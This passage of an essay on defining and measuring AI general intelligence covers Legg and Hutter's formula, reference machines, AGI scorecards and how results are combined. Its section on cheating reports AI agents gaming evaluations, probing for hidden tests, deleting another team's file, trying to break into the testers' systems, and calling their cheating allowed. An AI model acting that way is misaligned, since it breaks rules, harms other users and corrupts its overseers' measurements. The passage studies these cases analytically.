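Most authors choose goals that matter to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether they cover all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. It also separates definitions that require a system to do the tasks from those that only require it to be able to learn them.

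Designers of intelligence tests for people have faced the same kind of choice. Alfred Binet's test of 1905 had 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and counting coins. David Wechsler later thought that Binet's tests depended too much on language, which put deaf people and non-native speakers at a disadvantage, so he combined verbal tasks with nonverbal ones. Binet's scores predicted how well children did at school, which gave some support to his choice of tasks, but it is much less clear what a machine's score should predict.

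Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed giving machines the tests that psychologists have already validated, and counting an agent as intelligent if and only if it excels at all of them. Legg and Hutter object that such tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not a collection of special-purpose programs for common IQ questions. This assumption is safe for a human, and even for an ape, but a machine might be such a collection and be nearly useless at anything else.

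A list based on economic value takes its weights from the market. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Nilsson's employment test also counts what people get paid to do. The author then doesn't have to decide how much a dishwasher's job should count compared with a paralegal's. But prices are strange weights for a measure of intelligence. Looking after one's own children gets no weight because nobody pays for it. And when a machine makes a kind of work cheaper, its weight falls even though the work takes as much intelligence as before.

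Another option is to let researchers contribute whatever tests they think of to a common pool, as W. D. Smith suggested in 2006. Legg and Hutter consider his definition incomplete because it doesn't specify what the tests should be.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues complain that AI researchers generally pick tasks ad hoc. An aircraft designer can change the wind speed in a simulation and know from physics what the change means, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of how success at a board game relates to success at answering questions. Thórisson and colleagues want a theory that describes tasks by measurable features, such as the time and energy they take, so that researchers could compare systems that had faced different tasks. They do not think a standard set of tests would solve the problem, because it would go out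 of date and specialists would come to dominate it. Their work on the theory had only just begun, and even a complete theory would probably not settle the weights, because the energy a task takes does not determine how much the task should count.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid human preferences altogether by including every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. In their framework the agent and the environment take turns. In each cycle the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment's rules determine which actions lead to reward. To weight environments is therefore also to weight goals. The formula is:

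Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment over all time. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which total reward cannot exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Because total reward is limited, Legg and Hutter did not need a discount rate, which would make each reward count for less the longer the agent has to wait for it. If rewards lost 5% of their value per cycle, an agent would have little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. They did not want the definition to favor a particular planning horizon, since for every horizon some task requires a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

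K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long irregular string usually has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. Environments may involve chance, since the definition requires only that their probabilities be computable. The probabilities of coin tosses are computable, for example, even though the resulting sequence generally isn't.

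Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight, since there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an IQ test. When simple environments carry more weight, agents that prefer the simplest explanation, as most people do here, score higher on average.

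Each additional bit halves the weight, so the weights fall very quickly:

| K | Weight of the environment | Share of the weight at K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32, or about 0.03 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024, or about 0.001 | 1/32 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576, or about 0.000001 | 1/32,768 |

Suppose a specialist earns the full reward in one environment with K = 20 and nothing anywhere else. Its universal intelligence is about 0.000001. A generalist that earns a tenth of the possible reward in one environment with K = 5 gets about 0.003 from that environment alone, more than 3,000 times as much. As a group, complex environments matter more than this comparison suggests, because there are far more of them.

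This is essentially why Legg and Hutter expect a general agent to outscore a specialist. Deep Blue earns a very high reward in chess, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue fails to exploit even trivial patterns in simpler environments. They compare it with a program that keeps a table of which actions have been followed by reward after each observation, picks the best action so far 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise. This program would be hopeless at chess, but it benefits from some structure in a huge number of environments, so its universal intelligence is higher than Deep Blue's.

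Small improvements to this program raise its score further. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The table-keeping program cannot discover this, but a version that remembers the last two cycles can. In another environment, modeled on a playground slide, the agent earns a small reward in every cycle it rests at the bottom. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding back down earns sixteen times what resting would have earned in that cycle. An agent that considers only the next reward will mostly rest, but one that looks two steps ahead will climb. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected future reward, given the weights in the formula. No computer could run it, because K is not computable.

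The ordering of these simple agents is reasonable, but it is much harder to tell where people would rank. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses, and they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. If that is true, many readers would probably conclude that the formula measures something other than intelligence.

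### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the formula needs a reference machine, an idealized computer that fixes how programs are written and run. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. This constant usually matters little when measuring the complexity of long strings, but here K is in the exponent, so a difference of ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

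Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describe the measure as unbiased because it favors simple environments "no matter what they are". They acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure cannot be unbiased without a constraint on the choice of machine. He also proved a no-free-lunch result for a version of the measure that uses finite machines.

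The most damaging result is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which proves that a suitable choice of reference machine can push even AIXI's score close to zero. The proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterward.

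The choice of machine can also raise scores. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), some machine brings the policy's score as close to the maximum as one likes. This holds even for the policy of doing nothing, where the machine gives most of the weight to an environment in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever.

Nobody would choose these machines except to make this point, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. It is hard to say in general which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to derive an answer from how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the solution he was looking for does not exist. One could instead require that the chosen machine and some standard machine be able to simulate each other with short programs, but somebody would still have to choose the standard machine. Requiring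 a short program in only one direction would exclude very little. A biased machine can run every program written for an ordinary one with about ten extra bits, and still make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy for as long as that policy's expected reward is above 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, which brings back the problem of Ann and Ben. If two policies ever act differently in the same situation, some environment rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. Restricting the list to computable environments is therefore not enough to rank any policy above another. The ranking comes entirely from the weights, which depend on a machine that somebody has to pick.

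### A version that computers can run

Since K is not computable, nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate it by random sampling and call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate random programs, treat each one as an environment and average the agent's rewards. A program one bit longer is half as likely to be drawn, so the average weights shorter programs more heavily without anyone having to compute K.

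Their reference machine runs a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with only eight instructions. Legg and Veness discard any program that needs more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, and about 90% of programs stay within this limit. Rewards range from −100 to +100, and a random bit in each program decides whether to reverse their sign, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero. They tested six agents. In trials of 100,000 cycles the order, from highest to lowest, was:

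1. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI, which builds a model of its environment and simulates possible futures before it acts;
2. HLQ(λ), which works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate;
3. Q(λ), which learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each situation, and gives earlier actions some of the credit for a reward;
4. Q(0), a simpler version that credits only the latest action;
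5. Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores what it observes;
6. Random.

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials the scores fell, and MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking because its model takes a long time to learn. The other agents kept their order. MC-AIXI's score rose when it ran more simulations before each action. Letting it learn larger models stopped helping after a certain point, at least in trials of 50,000 cycles.

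When a test ranks agents as its designers expected, that is only weak evidence for the test. Legg and Veness also got about the same results when they changed the number of symbols available to the machine or swapped the order in which it outputs observations and rewards. That is more informative, but the changes were small and involved a single machine. Legg and Veness expect a machine based on the programming language Lisp to favor environments that programs can describe with lists, and one based on Prolog to favor environments with logical rules. They find it somewhat reassuring that BF was the first and only machine they tried. Their results do not conflict with Leike and Hutter's later result, because Leike and Hutter designed their machines to produce absurd scores. Most simple machines would plausibly rank these six agents in roughly the same way, but results from one machine are only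 weak evidence of that.

With environments weighted by program length, almost 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer. Programs with fewer than five symbols produced nothing very interesting, and by 30 symbols many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. They also report a related test, by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than a simple version of Q-learning, the method behind Q(0). They suspect that the environments in that test had random patterns of a kind that suits algorithms better than people. They may well be right, but that would mean the choice of environments decided the comparison.

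### Weighting by relevance to the real world

Ben Goertzel, who proposed the university test, responded by changing the weights. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), he wanted a definition that was neither too mathematically general nor too anthropomorphic. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) therefore defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as how well an agent achieves goals in environments, weighted by one probability distribution over goals and another over environments. He argues that humans and practical AI systems combine some universality with some specialization, and he wants the definition to reflect this.

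Legg and Hutter's formula gives far more weight to a strange puzzle with a 30-bit program than to navigating a city, because the city would take an enormous program to describe. Goertzel's definition allows the city to have more weight. It also separates goals from environments, so a kitchen can be a common environment in which making soup is a much more common goal than stacking the plates by weight. Legg and Hutter agree that a separate goal system would be more accurate, but they put the goal inside the environment mainly for convenience.

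Goertzel also defines a version of the measure that accounts for how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter think efficiency does not belong in the definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

Goertzel's approach requires someone to supply the two distributions. He describes a way to estimate his measures by observing a real system in a real environment, but the weights would depend on which environment is used. A fishing village and a trading floor would yield very different weights, so a trader who moved to the village might immediately become much less intelligent by this measure. Goertzel's approach at least makes the choice of weights explicit, whereas in Legg and Hutter's formula it is implicit in the reference machine.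 Yudkowsky's optimization power requires a probability distribution over outcomes but no weights for goals.

### Whether a universal measure is feasible

Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition for a different reason. They think a useful definition of AGI must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and they classify this one as infeasible. An agent with finite energy that spread it over infinitely many tasks would have almost none left for each, so an agent that concentrated on a limited set would outperform it on those tasks. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem.

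This is a weak objection to the formula. The no-free-lunch theorem requires equal weights, but the formula's weights are very unequal. They add up to at most 1, so a finite number of environments carries 99% of the total weight, and an agent could neglect all the others with little effect on its score. Abilities such as remembering what happened last time also help in many environments, so an agent does not have to divide its effort among them.

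An unreachable maximum score is also a poor reason to reject a measure. AIXI has the maximum score and cannot exist, but we can still compare agents that do exist. In principle, as Leike and Hutter note, a computable policy can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes by storing AIXI's first actions in a large enough table, though nobody knows how to fill in the table.

The objection is stronger against treating the formula as an engineering target. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that even standard planning problems become intractable in the worst case, so competence across arbitrary environments probably requires a lot of computation. A company that wanted to predict how proteins fold would do better to train a system for that purpose, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, than to raise a system's AIQ and hope that the system could then predict folding.

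Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. The word "useful" excludes an infinite number of pointless tasks, but they leave it undefined and regard its exact definition as a side issue. The definition is central to a measure of intelligence, because how fast a system learns depends on which tasks it is learning. A system could learn new video games within minutes but take years to learn plumbing, so its overall speed would depend on how much each counts.

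### The charge of parochialism

Critics usually complain that lists written by people measure how much a system resembles a person. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human chess player, is good at chess. He is extraordinary compared with other people, but it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and do not notice because they compare themselves with one another. Other animals can do things that humans cannot, such as navigating by echo, and a list based on bats' abilities would presumably include that skill and leave out chess.

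Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that this argument wrongly equates general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain extremely general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The fraction is indeed tiny, but if that ruled out generality, no physical system could be general, and the word would no longer distinguish a person from a thermostat.

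Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and deny that one scale could fit all agents. They imagine a man with Alzheimer's disease who makes his way to a museum in Manhattan, slowly and with wrong turns, because the regular grid of streets limits how lost he can get. Another man with the same condition loses his phone while hiking and cannot find his car, because the woods have no such grid. Barack and Jaegle therefore attribute intelligence to an agent together with its context, and consider comparisons between agents in different contexts ill-posed. They do accept comparisons on a particular task and measure. For example, the man in Manhattan would navigate more intelligently with a notebook of directions than without one.

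The no-free-lunch theorem provides a good reply to the charge that human lists of goals are parochial, since a list that favored no goal over any other could not distinguish between any two agents the theorem covers. The formal alternative also favors some goals, those that are short to write in a programming language that somebody designed, and it is not obvious why this is a better basis for judging intelligence than what matters to people. The charge does succeed against anyone who presents a human list as a measure of intelligence in general. It has much less force against someone who states what the list is for, such as an employer who wants to know whether a system can replace a paralegal and so has no reason to test its echolocation.

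With a short list of goals, one agent can beat another at every goal, and then the ranking doesn't depend on the weights. In the earlier example of machines A and B, the weights decided the ranking only because B was better at repairing bicycles. If A repaired 70% of them instead of 10%, it would beat B's 60% and be better at all three goals, so no choice of weights could reverse the order. An author who worries about parochial weights can look for pairs of agents like this, or at least check how much the weights have to change before the ranking does. A universal measure lacks this advantage, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this way over all computable environments.

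## Deciding when a goal is met and combining the results

After choosing the goals and their weights, an author still has to decide what counts as meeting each goal and how to combine the results into a verdict or a score. Either decision can change which agent ranks higher.

### Outcomes that nobody had in mind

Suppose the commuter is running late and phones in a bomb threat, so that the station holds the 8:15 until she arrives. She boards it and so achieves her goal as stated. The goal's author surely didn't mean to include such mornings, but a goal stated in words nearly always covers some outcomes that its author never considered. An outcome here is the whole course of the morning, not only how it ends, so the author could narrow the goal to exclude every morning on which she breaks the law. But a list of exclusions would probably never be complete. Excluding lawbreaking, for example,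 would still let her get the last seat by lying to a frail old man about the platform.

Some surprising routes to a goal are welcome, though. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) imagines a car factory that runs without people. When its robots find that a part is missing, they make a substitute from other parts and finish a car that works but differs from the design. They have succeeded if the goal was to build a working car, but not if it was to build the car in the blueprint, and the instruction "build a car" doesn't specify which. Yudkowsky thinks a definition of intelligence has to allow for creative shortcuts, and a judge who failed every unforeseen solution would fail some of the best ones.

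### When a shortcut counts as cheating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has to make such rulings about real agents. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal in a way the task was not meant to allow. Anyone can check whether an agent broke an explicit rule, but applying the rest of the definition requires knowing what the task's designers intended.

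In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment. The task requires hacking, so a break-in counts as success if it's against the target, but as cheating if it's against the computer that runs the test. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterward, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. AISI thinks some of this may be genuine misunderstanding, which is plausible when a rule depends partly on someone's intent.

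Some models cheat far more often than others. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It records the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files and did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

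With rates this far apart, the choice of whether to count cheating as success could easily decide a ranking. Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each reached the stated result in 90% of runs, including every run in which they cheated. They would tie if cheating counted as success, but would score 89.2% and 27.2% if it counted as failure. The 90% is an invented figure. Gray Swan's scenarios are also designed to reveal cheating, so the difference between the models may be much smaller on other tasks.

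There is more direct evidence from METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. It estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on them more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

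| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behavior is the same in every row. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it is not a neutral compromise. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

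Counting cheating as failure can underrate an agent, because one that steals the answer might have been able to work it out. Counting it as success gives credit for finding holes in the test, which is a real ability but usually not the one the test's designer wanted to measure. Where possible, it seems better to close the hole and run the task again. This requires detecting the cheating, which Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model judge did highly effectively in unambiguous cases. In ambiguous cases, such as the robots' makeshift car, even a full account of what happened may not settle whether it counts as success.

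An agent's score can also depend on what the rules let it use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model on a test that puts it in unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The second setup may be the fairer comparison, since a person taking the test would keep their train of thought, but whoever runs the test has to make that judgment.

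### All of the goals, most of them, or the average

Once each goal has a result, the simplest ways to combine the results are to require that every goal be met, to require that a certain number be met, or to take the average. Metaculus's questions on AGI require success on every task, while Marcus and Brundage's bet requires success on eight out of ten.

Two hypothetical household robots are given the same ten chores. The erratic robot has a 90% chance of doing each chore properly, independently of the others. The predictable robot always does nine of them properly and never manages the ironing.

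| Rule | Erratic robot | Predictable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing all ten chores | 35% | 0% |
| Chance of doing at least nine | 74% | 100% |
| Chance of doing at least eight | 93% | 100% |
| Average share of chores done | 90% | 90% |

The erratic robot has a 90% chance of doing each chore, so its chance of doing all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. Its chance of failing at exactly one is about 39%, so it does at least nine about 74% of the time. Both robots average nine chores, but the erratic one scores higher if every chore is required, and the predictable one scores higher if one failure is allowed. Most households would prefer the predictable robot if the chore it never does is ironing, which they can do themselves, but not if it is turning off the gas.

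Requiring an agent to meet every goal becomes very harsh as the list grows. An agent with a 99% chance on each of a hundred independent goals meets them all only 37% of the time. Extra attempts make the rule less strict, but how much less depends on whether the agent retries the whole list or each goal separately. If the erratic robot gets three attempts at the whole list and must do all ten chores in a single attempt, its chance rises from 35% to 72%. If it gets three attempts at each chore separately, its chance is 99%. The predictable robot has no chance either way.

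These figures also assume that success at one chore is independent of success at another. If the erratic robot instead did all ten chores on 90% of days and none on the rest, its success rate would be 90% for each chore and also 90% for all ten together. If it failed at exactly one chore every day, and at each chore equally often, it would still do each chore 90% of the time but would never do all ten. Success rates for the separate goals are therefore not enough to calculate how often an agent meets all of them.

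### Ten domains at ten percent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, apply a rule of this kind to a detailed list. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which results on mental tests rise and fall together. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad domains and give each a weight of 10%:

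| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, writing clearly | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, finding a hidden rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Updating a list of digits, following a film | 2% | 4% |
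| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Describing an image, mentally rotating a shape | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Recognizing speech, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The score is an average across domains, but a system counts as AGI only if it scores 100%, which requires full marks in every domain because none can contribute more than ten points. Many well-educated people would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues say that full marks represent someone highly proficient in every domain, not merely someone with a college degree. A blind person could not get the ten points for vision, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. The percentage therefore seems more useful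 than the pass-or-fail verdict.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best tests available at the time. This also makes it harder for developers to train a system on the exact questions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two testers may therefore give the same system different scores.

They chose equal weights to emphasize breadth, and they grant that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory is independent of any verdict about AI, but the choices of how to adapt its tests, weight them and set the pass mark are not, so whoever makes those choices should disclose them. The weights inside the domains are far from equal, and some are strange. Planning a sequence of actions to achieve a goal is worth one point out of a hundred,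 the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals would presumably give planning more weight.

GPT-5's score depends a good deal on the weights. Doubling the weight of general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics raises it from 57% to 66%, while doubling the weight of the three memory domains instead lowers it to 50%. But GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights for the ten domains would put GPT-4 ahead. The ranking of the two models is therefore much more secure than the claim that GPT-5 was slightly more than halfway to AGI.

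Leaving an ability out gives it a weight of zero. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that six of the theory's 16 broad abilities are physical or sensory, such as touch and movement, and that these six are excluded by Hendrycks and colleagues. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight, because the body plays a part in human thought. If GPT-5's 57% counted as its score on the other half and it scored zero on sensorimotor ability, its total would be about 29%.

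### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging domain scores, whatever the weights, because a high score in mathematics can then make up for having no memory. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, and that a complex machine can do no more than its weakest component allows. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They say that a system with a total score of 90% but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each domain along with the total.

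Fourati's remedy is a family of averages that differ in how much they penalize uneven scores. The ordinary average doesn't penalize them at all. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, does penalize them, and it is zero if any score is zero. The harmonic mean penalizes them more heavily. Fourati averages over the whole range from the ordinary to the harmonic mean, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

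The stricter averages are very sensitive to the weakest domain. If GPT-5's long-term memory storage improved from nothing to 30% of full marks, its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%. This sensitivity makes the exact figures hard to trust. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down, so the reported geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% when the true value is zero. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have given about 8%, and the 24% also depends partly on this arbitrary number. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, since an easier test would have given higher percentages.

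Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends partly on what counts as success. A model without long-term memory can keep a transcript of every earlier conversation and reread it before answering. If someone asks for yesterday's grocery list, the model gives the right answer, which meets the goal if that person only wants the groceries. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and chose to test abilities separately partly so that they wouldn't hide weaknesses. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on work that lasts days or weeks. If so, a list of goals that includes longer tasks would expose the weakness, and no one would have to decide how a system is allowed to remember.

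### Graded scales of generality

A graded scale sorts systems into a few levels, which avoids the false precision of a percentage. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, includes two five-level scales. The scale from Morris and colleagues (2023) measures how well a system performs, and the one from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) measures how many kinds of task it has mastered.

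| Level | Performance (Morris and colleagues) | Breadth (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging: as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Several domains that require different abilities |
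| 4 | Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Most domains of human cognitive tasks |
| 5 | Superhuman: better than all people | Every human cognitive task |

Morris and colleagues combine their levels with a division into narrow and general systems. They count cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but do not require a system to have a body. The tasks should have real-world value, but the system only needs to be capable of them, since laws or safety concerns might keep it from being deployed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that "narrow or general" leaves out everything in between, so their own scale grades breadth.

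Using both scales gives a system two grades, and neither scale specifies how to weigh them against each other. A superhuman chess program has the highest grade for performance and the lowest for breadth. A system that is competent at most cognitive tasks has a 2 for performance and a 4 for breadth. Most people would call the second system more intelligent, but that judgment doesn't follow from either scale.

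The levels also depend on how the tasks are divided into domains. A system that has mastered mathematics, writing and programming, but not vision, hearing or social judgment, has mastered three of six domains, which is not a majority. If we count algebra and geometry as separate domains, the same system has mastered four of seven and moves from level 3 to level 4 without learning anything.

### The argument against a single scale

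There may be no single right way to combine the results. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. An agent can be good at one kind of goal and bad at another, and there are a great many kinds of goals and environments. To get a single number, someone has to sort them into types, weight the types and choose a rule for combining the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any way of doing this is arbitrary. For example, if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different figure. The argument also applies to a rule that penalizes serious weaknesses, like Fourati's, because someone still has to choose the penalty.

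This might matter little if agents good at one thing were generally good at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that AI will mostly be "strange intelligence", which combines abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few people would make. Chatbots trained on vast amounts of text have had trouble counting. Image classifiers recognize objects under a huge range of conditions, but changes invisible to people may consistently cause them to misclassify an image. Researchers found that the classifiers were responding to real features of the images that people do not notice, so these mistakes do not show that the systems had learned nothing. Optical illusions reliably fool people too, but we don't take this as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

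If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, neither a bizarre mistake on one task nor an excellent result on an IQ test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

The argument is convincing. GPT-5's overall score is 57% with equal weights, 24% by Fourati's method and perhaps 29% with half the weight on controlling a body, all from the same or nearly the same domain scores. But the argument does not rule out every comparison. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

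### Whether results rise and fall together

The strongest argument for a single score is *g*, the general factor that links people's results on different mental tests. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes it as common to all cognitive tasks. When results are linked in this way, the choice of tasks and weights matters much less.

A calculation shows why. Correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of results rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose two psychologists each make a test from five tasks, with no task in common, and weight all the tasks equally. If every pair of the ten tasks has a correlation of 0.5 and the results on each task are equally spread out, the psychologists' total scores have a correlation of 0.83, so they will mostly agree about who did better despite using different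 tasks. If the pairs have a correlation of only 0.1, the totals have a correlation of 0.36, and the psychologists will often disagree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the general point, saying that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations are weak.

There is some evidence that AI results are correlated as well. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of a language model's training. Capabilities that all rise with computation tend to rise together, so a single score could rank the models in such a sample fairly well.

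This evidence is weaker than the evidence from people. The pattern may exist only because developers with more computing power make models that are better at most things, and it could weaken if developers began to train models for different purposes. The evidence also cannot reveal an ability that all the models lack. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, scores rose in seven domains and stayed the same in three, and both models got zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a sample gets zero on a test, that test cannot correlate with any other, so a statistician could find a strong general factor in the other results and see no sign of the missing ability.

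A common factor among language models therefore gives little support for using one scale to compare them with people. We can safely assume that a person who gets full marks in mathematics will remember a conversation the next day, but the same assumption would have been wrong for GPT-5, which also got full marks.

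## Whether meeting the goals shows intelligence

Someone who plays chess well is probably good at learning difficult things in general, because nobody is born knowing how to play. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet points out that this inference is safe only for people. A machine can play well because it has stored answers, or because its developers prepared it in ways that no person could match. It may also have better tools than the people it competes with. Test designers can address each of these problems, but every remedy has some drawback.

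### A machine that looks up its answers

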